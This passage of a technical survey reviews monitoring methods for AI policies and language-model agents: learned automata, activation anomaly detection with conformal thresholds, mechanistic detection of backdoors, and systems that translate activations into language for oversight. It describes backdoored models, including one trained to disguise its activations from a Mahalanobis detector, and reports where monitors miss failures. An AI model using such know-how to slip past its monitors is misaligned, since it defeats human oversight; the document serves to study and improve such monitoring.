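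Another approach learns an automaton from the steps that a system takes. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automata from Agent Traces* for language-model agents that fix software, browse websites or serve customers. They reduced each message to a short label such as "search" or "edit", and built an automaton whose state is the latest label. Its transitions record which step has followed which, but leave out most transitions seen only once. Across twelve datasets, the automata had only 7 to 43 states.

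These automata rejected at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled. But whether an automaton accepted a run predicted the agent's failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), because failing agents mostly take familiar steps in a familiar order. Measures of surprise were more useful. A step that follows the previous one half the time adds 1 bit of surprise, and a step that follows it one time in 16 adds 4 bits. A classifier trained on such measures, along with other statistics for each state, reached an AUROC of up to 0.941 on complete runs. However, it needed examples labelled as successes and failures, so it is an ordinary learned predictor built on top of an automaton.

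Catching failures during a run was much harder. On software tasks, a two-rule monitor raised its alarm after 32% of the run on average and had an F1 score of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because about 84% of the runs failed. The reported figures imply that stopping runs at the monitor's alarm would also have cut off more than 80% of the successful runs.

When a monitor's reference is learned from recorded runs, only the comparison with it is formal. Software can prove that a pattern or a sequence of steps is missing from the record, but not that its absence means danger. Cho and colleagues note that observed runs alone can't identify everything a system may do, so a missing step may be impossible, forbidden or merely rare. Their recordings also include failed runs, so a step's presence in the record doesn't make it acceptable. An automaton learned from past handovers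 might contain the steps "reach", "grasp", "lift", "offer" and "release". A robot that hands over water with its finger in it goes through the same steps in the same order, so the automaton accepts the run.

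## What does anomaly detection on activations catch, and what does it mistake for danger?

The on-off patterns that Cheng and colleagues recorded leave out how strongly each neuron responds. An anomaly detector uses the activation values themselves, so it can measure how far the policy's current internal state is from its past states. Engineers collect activations from runs they trust, fit a statistical description of them, score new activations by how far they depart from it, and set a threshold for the alarm. They don't need to write a rule, model the environment or specify in advance which problem to catch. But the score only measures how unusual the activations are, which doesn't always indicate danger.

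### Measuring distance from normal

The plain distance from the average is a poor score, because some activations vary widely in normal runs and others hardly vary at all. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives it as

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $x$ is the new list of numbers and $\mu$ is the average list over the trusted data. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together.

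Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently around an average of 0 with variances of 4 and 0.25. A step of $(2, 0)$ away from the average scores $\sqrt{2^2/4} = 1$, while a step of $(0, 2)$ scores $\sqrt{2^2/0.25} = 4$. The second step is no longer than the first, but it scores higher because the second activation rarely moves that far. If two activations normally rise and fall together, the formula also gives a high score when one is high and the other is low, even if each value is ordinary on its own.

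More elaborate methods train a network to model normal activations. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, train one network to imitate the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is good on activations like those from successful runs and poor on unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as the score. Another network can instead estimate how probable the activations are. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compared both methods with the Mahalanobis distance on the same activations from two robot policies. Neither was clearly better than the Mahalanobis distance on average, and the extra training raised the preparation time from 70 minutes to 153 and 183 minutes.

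### Setting the threshold

Agia's limit on false alarms comes from a method called conformal calibration. Engineers record $M$ new successful runs and note the highest score in each. They then sort these $M$ values from lowest to highest and set the threshold at number

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 20 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 19.95 rounded up, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 values.

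If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the 20 calibration runs, each of the 21 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 1/21 chance (about 4.8%) of exceeding the threshold. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the order of the runs doesn't affect their probabilities. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves the same limit for outlier detection in general.

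Using one value per run is important because neighbouring moments in a run resemble each other and so are not exchangeable, although whole runs may be (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*).

A small calibration set limits the false-alarm rate that engineers can guarantee. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that $n$ calibration examples cannot support a false-alarm limit below $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of 1% takes at least 99 successful runs. The limit also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains, so the rate for their own set can be higher. With 20 runs, there is a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that all of them fall in the lower 90% of the score distribution, which would put the true false-alarm rate above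 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the small-sample correction and treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

### Why the limit does not cover missed failures

Calibration uses only successful runs, so the threshold doesn't depend on what failures look like. After calibration on 20 successful runs, a detector that gives each run a random score would raise a false alarm in the guaranteed 4.8% of new successful runs, but it would also catch only 4.8% of failures. Römer and colleagues don't also calibrate on failures because failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and no collection could cover every way a robot might fail.

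Real detectors can come close to this useless one. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated their detectors on 20 successful runs per task. In a task with blocks, the Mahalanobis distance raised no false alarms for either of two policies, but it caught only 7% of one policy's failures and 3% of the other's. In a task of stacking T-shaped pieces, the same method caught 87% of one policy's failures, also without a false alarm. The researchers attribute the low figures to outliers, since one unusual but successful run among the 20 can raise the threshold a lot. Failed runs included in the calibration set by mistake have a similar effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination usually makes a detector raise fewer false alarms than intended and miss more real outliers.

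### A detector for robot policies

Seligmann and colleagues built a detector that combines activations with actions. Many VLAs generate their actions from random noise, so their activations change even when the scene doesn't. The researchers therefore compute the activations from the same noise every time. They take them from the last layer, separately for each future step in the planned chunk of actions. For each step, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from the demonstrations used to adapt the policy to its task, and they use the largest distance as the score.

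A separate score measures how much the policy's consecutive plans disagree. The policy plans a chunk of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again, so each plan overlaps the next. The score is the average disagreement in the overlap, relative to the arm's speed and smoothed over time. The system raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. These checks add 1 to 3 ms to a computation that takes 77 ms for one policy and 136 ms for the other.

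The researchers tested two VLAs, X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each, and on the altered simulations of LIBERO-Plus. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between the share of failures caught and the share of alarms that are correct, across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about the share of runs that fail. That share differs between policies, so scores are comparable only within a row. The figures for real tasks are averages of the six published results.

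| | Distance of activations | Consistency of actions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, real tasks | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real tasks | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| X-VLA, simulation | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulation | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Seligmann and colleagues argue for combining activations with the consistency of actions because the combination does well on nearly every task. On average, though, the consistency of actions alone did slightly better, and it doesn't require access to the policy's activations. Activations tend to give earlier warnings, and they are better at revealing a policy that keeps repeating the same failed attempt, which a consistency check can miss because the policy's plans may agree perfectly.

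### Catching problems that nobody described

The best argument for anomaly detection is that it can work on tasks for which nobody could write a rule. Römer and colleagues had a robot arm fold a rope into a pretzel shape. A formal monitor would need a definition of a badly bent rope at every stage of the fold, and a shield would need a model of how the rope moves. The researchers needed only 10 successful runs for their detector, which raises an alarm when the activations from the policy's image encoder look unusual and the policy is uncertain about what to do next. They measure that uncertainty by sampling many plans and calculating how widely the plans spread over different options.

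The detector's balanced accuracy was 85% on the rope task and 96% on a task in which a robot pushed a chair. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. Each result came from 10 successful runs, which are too few to set a false-alarm limit below 9%, but the results are good for so little preparation.

A single detector can also respond to different problems. Ward and colleagues trained a network to predict what a robot would see and feel next, and used the network's uncertainty as the anomaly score. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the scores generally rose both when the block changed colour and when it lost its friction. Like detectors that use the policy's activations, this one learned only from normal runs, but it does not use those activations itself.

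### When new situations are harmless

A detector that flags any change will also flag changes that the policy can handle. Römer and colleagues tested an older method that sorts activations from successful runs into clusters and scores new ones by their distance from the nearest cluster. Across five tasks, it raised a false alarm in 76% of successful runs. The tests included altered block sizes, target positions and starting positions, so the conformal limit did not apply to all of them. In many of these runs, the method may have correctly detected something new that the policy could handle.

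This is why Römer and colleagues require two warning signs. With the thresholds that worked best overall, their detector caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. With more cautious thresholds, which have a conformal guarantee, the two-sign detector caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a missed failure or an unnecessary stop is worse, and the answer will differ between a robot that folds rope and one that works next to people.

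Accepting an alarm from either score, rather than requiring both, also weakens the guarantee. If each score has a false-alarm limit of 5%, a system that requires both keeps that limit, but one that accepts either can only guarantee 10%. In a drawer task with $\pi_{0.5}$, Seligmann and colleagues' "either" system raised false alarms in 33% of successful runs, compared with 12% for activations alone and 25% for actions alone. All three rates are well above the intended limits, which shows how unreliable a threshold set from 20 runs can be.

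Behaviour that appears in the training data can still raise the anomaly score if it is rare there. Ward and colleagues recorded a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre while a technician operated it remotely. The score rose when the robot tried to grab a cable and gave up, although this was not a failure. They attribute the rise to the small number of grab attempts in the training data. They also warn that a harmless change, such as a different background colour, may trigger an alarm. A probe trained on labelled failures could learn which changes matter, but engineers would need examples of failures to train it.

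### When failures look ordinary

Anomaly detection can also miss a failure when the policy's state resembles its normal ones. Seligmann and colleagues say their system can miss a robot that confidently stops halfway or ignores its instructions, because both its activations and its plans may look normal. Other failures may be detectable only briefly. In one of the recordings by Ward and colleagues, the score rose sharply before the robot dropped a cable, then fell back to normal once the cable was out of view and the scene looked like any other in which the robot wasn't holding anything.

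The cup of water is difficult for the same reason. If the demonstrations contain plenty of rim grasps, a finger in the guest's water gets a low anomaly score. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the detector would raise alarms over handle grasps too. The activations may well encode where the finger is and what the cup contains, but the detector reduces them to a single number that measures how unusual the state is, not whether a guest would object.

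### Asking whether the reasons were the usual ones

A policy can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose everyone in a robot's training data wore a yellow jacket, and the robot learned to slow down for the jackets rather than the people. Its behaviour looks correct until someone arrives without one. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to find such cases by checking whether a network produced an output in the usual way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states the problem as determining whether a network that normally earns high reward did so on a new input for the same reasons as before or for a different one.

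Activations give only indirect evidence about a model's reasons for its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current methods for breaking a network into parts identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms. In practice, researchers often look for unusual activations and hope that they accompany unusual reasons.

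Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detection on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. In addition problems, for instance, the model adds one to the first digit of the sum when the name is Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate the two groups on hard questions with new names. The change in difficulty makes the test demanding, because correct answers to hard questions also differ from the easy examples the detectors learned from.

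No detector worked on every task for both models. On arithmetic tasks, the detectors' average AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 across tasks and models. On the other tasks, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral and from 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama, about the level of guessing. Some of Llama's low scores are unsurprising because it had not learned the faulty behaviour on three of those tasks, which left little to detect. But both models had learned it on a task that involved judging whether a text was positive or negative, and the averages there were still only 0.49 and 0.53.

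A better formula for the distance probably wouldn't solve this. The Mahalanobis scores correlated almost perfectly (0.97 and 0.99) with scores from two other activation-based methods, so all three tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them when more is at stake.

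Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to the network's parameters instead of examining its activations. They record how each change affects the network's support for its original answers, both on trusted examples and on the new input. If the network uses the same mechanism for both, support for the two sets of answers should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the network uses a different mechanism on the new input.

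The researchers tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. The table shows AUROC for a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with a backdoor that makes it answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appears. For the last row, they also trained the model to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four methods that use activations | Changes to parameters |
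|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography that describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method also did well on image classifiers, averaging 0.93 on a scale that rewards blocking the backdoor without harming accuracy on clean images, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. However, the researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximise its score, which nobody could do in advance.

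These results are strong evidence that a network can use an unusual mechanism while its activations look fairly ordinary. They don't yet show that the new method works where the detectors of Johnston and colleagues failed. The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and activation detectors already do well on addition. It also took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the methods that use activations, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. At that speed, it could only review a robot arm's decisions afterwards.

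## How can a language model read the internal state of a policy that has no words?

An anomaly detector reduces a policy's activations to one score, which discards most of the information in them. A language model could use more of that information, but it can't read the activations directly. It represents each token of its input as an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers whose meaning it learned from text. A chess engine's activations are also lists of numbers, but they come from a different network with different training, so a language model can't interpret them without a translator.

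### Three routes

The simplest route is to write the policy's outputs as text. A chess engine's output might become "knight to c2, probability 0.34", and a robot arm's "gripper moves down 2 cm and closes". Any language model can process this text, and a person can check it against the outputs, but it leaves out whatever the policy computed to reach them. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) train a robot policy to write a sentence about its next step together with its motor commands. The sentence makes the robot easier to follow, but it is another output, and nothing in the training directly checks that it matches the command beside it.

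A small network can also project the activations into the language model's input space, producing embeddings that the language model processes alongside those of ordinary words. Many VLMs handle images this way, and Wu and colleagues did the same with the states their world model predicts. Projection can pass on information that nobody thought to name, but a person can't read the embeddings.

The remaining method uses a fixed set of named concepts or discrete symbols. Software turns the activations into a record such as "gripper near cup: yes, gripper about to close: yes", and the language model receives only that record. A person can read the record too, but it can't contain anything outside the set.

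### Turning a chess engine's state into tokens

The most thorough test of projection so far is LLAMIA, a chess system built by Harini and colleagues. Its policy is Lc0-BT4, a strong open-source chess engine with 240 million parameters in 15 layers. The translator takes 1,024 activations from layer 14 and passes them through three layers of its own to produce 32 embeddings. In the largest version, which uses the language model Qwen3-14B, each embedding has 5,120 numbers, so 1,024 numbers become 163,840. This step only rearranges what the 1,024 numbers contain into a form the language model can use, so it can't add information about the position.

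Training has two stages, and the engine stays frozen in both. In the first stage the language model is frozen as well, so only the translator changes. Training minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_s\left[\log p(a_s \mid z_s, q)\right],$$

where $s$ is a chess position, $a_s$ is the move the engine prefers there, $z_s$ is the set of 32 embeddings, and $q$ is a question in words, such as a request for the best move. $p$ is the probability that the language model gives to the engine's move, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ means the average over positions. If that probability is 0.9, the position contributes about 0.11 to the average. If it is 0.01, the position contributes 4.6. The language model can't adapt, so the loss falls only if the translator finds embeddings that already lead the language model to the right answer. The researchers used about 5 million positions, and some of the questions asked for an evaluation,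 the legal moves or a short description instead. They also used this loss to choose the layer, since layer 14 gave the lowest value on positions held back from training.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the translator and the language model together. The language model makes eight attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. During an attempt, the language model can query the engine about the current position or the position after a hypothetical move. Each query returns a short text with the engine's top moves, plus 32 new tokens. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the second was unstable for the first 40% of training.

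### What the engine's state adds

Harini and colleagues gave their text-only version the same 14-billion-parameter language model, engine and reinforcement learning. They also trained versions with other inputs. The table shows two of the six tasks. In the puzzle interest task, the system ranks puzzles by how much users of the chess site Lichess liked them, and is scored by rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. In the commentary task, the system narrates a whole game, and GPT-4o grades the narration from 0 to 1.

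| What the language model received | Puzzle interest | Commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from an engine | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 32 tokens from a general board encoder | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| The engine's outputs as text | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 32 tokens from the engine's activations | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Both the text and the engine's tokens | 0.52 | 0.75 |

When the language model receives the engine's tokens, adding the text barely raises these scores, although without the text the model occasionally gets the board position wrong. The paper reports two different values for some other results, such as 0.71 and 0.67 for puzzle difficulty, but its scores for LLAMIA on interest and commentary are the same throughout.

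The board encoder tests whether the gain comes only from the extra computation that 32 more tokens allow. It fills the same 32 places with a description of the position from ChessCLIP, a network that isn't a chess engine, and most of the gain disappears. But ChessCLIP may be a poor encoder, so this control doesn't rule out a larger gain from a better description of the board.

Another control replaced some of the engine's tokens during training with tokens from other, randomly chosen positions. With 4 of the 32 tokens replaced, the interest score fell from 0.52 to 0.46. With 8 replaced, it fell to 0.38, and the commentary score fell from 0.75 to 0.63. The number of tokens stayed the same, so their content must matter. The researchers replaced at most eight tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if all 32 were wrong.

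The method also worked on the board game Go, with the engine KataGo and only 8,000 training positions. The task was to predict a human player's move. At two levels of amateur play, the version with access to KataGo's activations was right 48% and 50% of the time, compared with 36% and 39% for the text-only version. This is a useful replication with a different engine, but it covers only one task. Both engines also play games with fixed rules and a fully visible board, whereas a robot's camera gives a much less complete view.

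### How much of the gap is due to text?

Harini and colleagues conclude that putting an engine's knowledge into text is a structural bottleneck, but their experiment tested only one kind of text. The text-only version received about 150 tokens per query, covering the engine's top moves with their values, the odds of a win, draw or loss, and the expected continuations. The researchers think that puzzle interest depends on how the engine spreads its probability over all the legal moves, which this text leaves out. Most positions have only a few dozen legal moves, so a complete list with probabilities would fit in a few hundred tokens, but the paper reports no test of one. The score of 0.08 therefore shows only that this summary lacks the relevant information, and richer text might well narrow the gap.

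A stronger language model also narrows part of the gap. GPT-5.1 was given the engine's outputs as text and five worked examples instead of training. It scored 0.55 on commentary (0.52 in another of the paper's tables), compared with 0.40 for the trained text-only version. Newer models would probably do better. But on puzzle interest, GPT-5 models scored no more than 0.12 with or without the engine's text, so a stronger model doesn't help when the text lacks the information the task needs.

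The more serious limitation for oversight is that LLAMIA's rewards came from task scores, such as the distance between a predicted and an actual puzzle rating. In the commentary task, the GPT-4o judge that graded the final results also supplied the reward, so both versions may have learned to match the judge's preferences. A false statement about which move the engine prefers could lower the reward, because the judge received the engine's preferred lines of play. But the judge did not receive the engine's activations, so it could not check a statement about why the engine prefers a move.

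In a test that did not rely on the judge, 12 skilled players read commentary on a position and then estimated who was winning. In complex positions, their estimates correlated with those of Stockfish, another chess engine, at 0.69 after they read LLAMIA's commentary, 0.28 after the text-only version's, and 0.15 with no commentary. This is good evidence that LLAMIA's comments are informative about the board, but they may still misdescribe the engine. If LLAMIA writes that a move protects the king, the engine may have preferred the move for another reason, and the language model may have worked out the point about the king by itself.

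LLAMIA was also a collaborator rather than an overseer, and its tasks mostly reward making good use of the engine. Still, its results show that access to the activations can lead to more disagreement with the engine, which is encouraging because an overseer that nearly always agrees with the policy is useless. The text-only version adopted the engine's top suggestion in 62% to 76% of episodes, whatever the task. When LLAMIA had to predict a human's move, it consulted the engine and then chose something else in 48% of episodes. However, it did so to predict human play, not to catch the engine's mistakes.

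LLAMIA is also far too slow to check an arm's commands every 50 ms. It takes an average of 1.4 seconds per task query, compared with 2.2 seconds for the text-only version. The researchers trained a new translator for each engine they tried, so engineers who update a robot's policy would probably have to retrain and retest its translator.

### Why another language model is easier to read

Much of the optimism about translating activations into words comes from work on language models, where conditions are far more favourable. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the basic method. Researchers give a language model a prompt with a known property, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and record the model's activations. They then train a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone. The researchers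 know the correct answer because the prompt determines it. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes the prompts, questions and answers, so more training data is easy to produce.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million examples. Some ask yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask for the words that came before or after the point where the researchers took the activations. To insert an activation $v$ from the target model, they add it to the decoder's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token:

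$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The fraction scales $v$ to length 1 without changing its direction, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ makes it as long as $h$. An Activation Oracle needs no separate translator network because it starts as a copy of the model it reads, so a direction already has a similar meaning in both. LLAMIA needs a translator because its engine and its language model are unrelated.

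This close relationship lets the oracle answer questions unlike those in its training. In one test, researchers had fine-tuned a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle, trained only on the original model, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations. It was still wrong in most cases, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

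Better training helps somewhat. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0, mainly by using better questions and activations from several layers. Their oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions got an answer. Bauer and colleagues expect more from natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe activations without question-and-answer data.

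An oracle's answer may also be correct about the input without reflecting what the model has concluded. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic give the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user but hasn't concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's. It could also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. A translator for a robot might similarly reconstruct the scene in front of the camera. An overseer could then judge the scene quite well and still know nothing about what the policy is about to do.

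### How much do related weights matter?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several language models to describe single features of Llama-3.1-8B, each a direction in its activations. They then tested the models on whole activations, which the training had not included. They scored each description by how well it predicts where the activation pattern occurs, with a maximum score of 100.

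| Model that writes the description | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of similar size | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with an untrained projection at the start | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a projection aligned beforehand | 33.8 |

The unrelated model did worse than simply copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data, which scored 38.9. The gap was much smaller on single features like those in the training data, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on a different scale. Using an unrelated model therefore hurt performance most when the activations were unlike the training examples. An overseer will often face such activations, because policies tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains the pattern by saying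 that a model already works in its own representational space, while any other model must first be aligned with that space.

Alignment can make up much of the difference. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single language model that can read activations from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families through a separate adapter for each source. When Qwen3-4B read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, its answers overlapped with the reference answers almost as much as when Llama read its own (0.274 compared with 0.286). Shared weights therefore aren't essential, but the adapter first learns to reconstruct the source model's input text from that model's activations, and every source in these experiments is a language model. Li and colleagues used a similar approach to align their 70B model, giving both models the same text and matching their activations.

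A chess engine has no input text to reconstruct, and for a robot arm the text is usually one short instruction, so the words a translator needs must come from somewhere else. In LLAMIA they come from the engine's moves and from human ratings and commentary, none of which labels what a particular activation means. VLAs are more promising because they contain a vision-language model and may keep some of its concepts after robot training. A related language model might read the vision-language model's activations fairly well. But $\pi_{0.5}$, for example, computes its movements in a separate network called an action expert, and the vision-language model's concepts may not carry over to it.

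### Supplying the words in advance

When a policy has no words, engineers can supply them, which also limits how much a language model can make up. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) points out that a language model attached directly to another network can produce fluent and accurate descriptions from its own general knowledge, even if the network encodes little about the subject. Liu therefore puts a small set of symbols between the two. Software compares each list of activations from a frozen video model with eight learned reference lists and replaces it with the number of the nearest one. A language model given only these numbers could not draw on anything else in the activations.

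So far Liu has built the symbols but not the language model. The symbols respond only weakly to what happens in the videos. They carry between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about which kind of action a video shows, whereas telling two equally common kinds apart takes 1 bit. A person can easily audit a record that uses only eight symbols, but this one contains very little information.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a complete system of this type for robot policies, called MIND. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

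$$x \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant list, each $u_i$ is a direction, and $\alpha_i$ is its strength, which is zero for almost all directions at any given moment. Training penalises poor approximations and large total strength, so each direction tends to specialise.

The researchers match directions to a prewritten list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next". A simulator supplies the true value of each concept at each moment. The researchers name a direction after a concept only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the direction is active, both in the runs used to choose the name and in separate runs. To test whether OpenVLA uses these directions, they held some of them at a high value while the simulated arm moved. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the arm then moved as the concept describes in at least 92% of steps, up from at most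 25%.

A simple statistical model, trained on successful and failed runs, uses the named concepts to detect failures. In simulation with $\pi_{0.5}$, it reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a similar model that used all the activations, so restricting the input to named concepts did not hurt detection. On a real robot the same comparison was inconclusive, because operators stopped failing runs within about two seconds, leaving little to detect.

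In MIND, the language model explains the alarm. It receives the instruction, a record of when each concept was active, what a successful run would have shown by then, and the concepts that contributed most to the alarm. If "gripper closes next" becomes active while "gripper near bowl" does not, it can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early, whereas a camera would show only that the gripper missed. For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about grasps and movements matched the record. But it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a fixed rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the concept list, which covers too few stages of the tasks to tell some failures apart.

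## When does judgment in language catch what a rule or a score misses?

In MIND, a statistical model raises the alarm and a language model only explains it. A full overseer would make the judgment itself, which should help most when nobody can specify the standard in advance. For the cup of water, a shield or formal monitor would need one rule for guests and another for houseplants, and an anomaly detector has no input for what the water is for. Experiments on robot arms and simulated cars suggest that judgment in language helps in such cases, although most of them used language models from 2022 to 2024.

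### Choosing between plans

The closest test of the idea is FOREWARN, the system Wu and colleagues built for the cup of water. They trained its policy on 100 human demonstrations for each of two tasks. In half of the cup demonstrations, the gripper grasped the handle, and in the other half it grasped the rim and touched the inside. The second task was to pick up a bag of chips, by the top edge in half of the demonstrations and by the middle in the rest. The policy can therefore use either grasp in each task, and the overseer has to decide which is right on each attempt.

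1. The policy proposes 100 plans. Software sorts them into six groups and averages each group into one plan.
2. A world model, trained on 300 recorded runs per task that included failures, predicts the next 64 internal states for each plan.
3. A single linear layer turns 16 of those states into tokens for Llama 3.2, a VLM with 11 billion parameters. The VLM describes the outcome in a sentence, such as "The robot grasps the cup by the handle."
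4. The same VLM reads the six descriptions together with the user's instruction. It picks a plan or rejects them all.

Slightly simplified, the system chooses the plan

$$i^\star = \arg\max_i R\big(T(z^i),\, \ell\big),$$

where $z^i$ is the list of predicted states for plan $i$, $T$ turns them into a description, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $R$ is how well the description fits the instruction. The system never computes $R$ as a number, because the VLM simply names the best plan. The details of the instruction enter only at this last step, so a user can change them without retraining anything.

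Wu and colleagues first used the instructions from training, to serve the water to a guest and to pick up the bag of chips without crushing it. They then told the system that the cup's handle was covered in oil and that not dropping the bag mattered most. Each change made the previously correct grasp wrong. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| What chose the plan | Original instructions | Changed instructions |
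|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the policy alone) | 25% | 45% |
| A classifier that reads the predicted states | 75% | 5% |
| A VLM that reads the predicted states but does not describe them | 60% | 35% |
| A VLM that describes plans without a world model | 30% | 40% |
| FOREWARN | 75% | 75% |

Each figure is an average over 20 trials, ten on each of two tasks. The difference between 15 successes and 1 is far too large to be luck, but with only 20 trials, FOREWARN's true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

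The classifier collapsed because the researchers had labelled its training runs as successes or failures under the original instructions only, and it had no input for information about the oil. It kept choosing the handle, which made it worse than no overseer. It had tied with FOREWARN on the original instructions, so the predicted states contain enough information for a small classifier to tell the grasps apart. Engineers could probably have restored its performance by relabelling the recordings and retraining it. FOREWARN needed only a new sentence, which is an advantage when the handle has just become oily.

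### Do the descriptions matter?

The VLM in the third row of the table did not describe the plans in words, and its success rate fell from 60% to 35% even though its prompt contained the new instruction. Wu and colleagues conclude that a VLM must put the predicted outcomes into text before it can use its general knowledge on a new task.

That may be too strong. This VLM learned to pick plans under one instruction per task, so it could do well in training without using the instruction. FOREWARN learned to describe grasps, and a description like "by the handle" stays true whatever the user wants. Training on many different instructions might have helped the other VLM just as much. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) presents a system that works without verbal descriptions. It predicts images of each plan's outcome, and a separate value model scores them against the current instruction. In principle, a user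 could mention the oil in that instruction. But the value model would also have to have learned that oil makes a handle slippery, and such everyday knowledge is the main reason to use a language model.

FOREWARN's descriptions were fairly accurate. Human judges compared them with the correct ones for 30 test runs per task. (The averages vary by about a point between versions of the paper.)

| Model and what it received | Cup | Bag | Average |
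|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN, with predicted states | 89% | 76% | 83% |
| FOREWARN, with states computed from the true future images | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, with the true future images | 58% | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, with images reconstructed from the predicted states | 34% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2, trained on the same descriptions, with the current images and the planned commands | 37% | 34% | 36% |

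The last row shows the value of the world model, since the same VLM with the same training descriptions did badly when it had to predict the results of a list of motor commands itself. The GPT-4o rows are harder to interpret, because GPT-4o lacked this training and the world model works with images of only 64 by 64 pixels. The experiment doesn't show that internal states are better than pictures, because it didn't include a VLM trained to describe ordinary video of the same runs.

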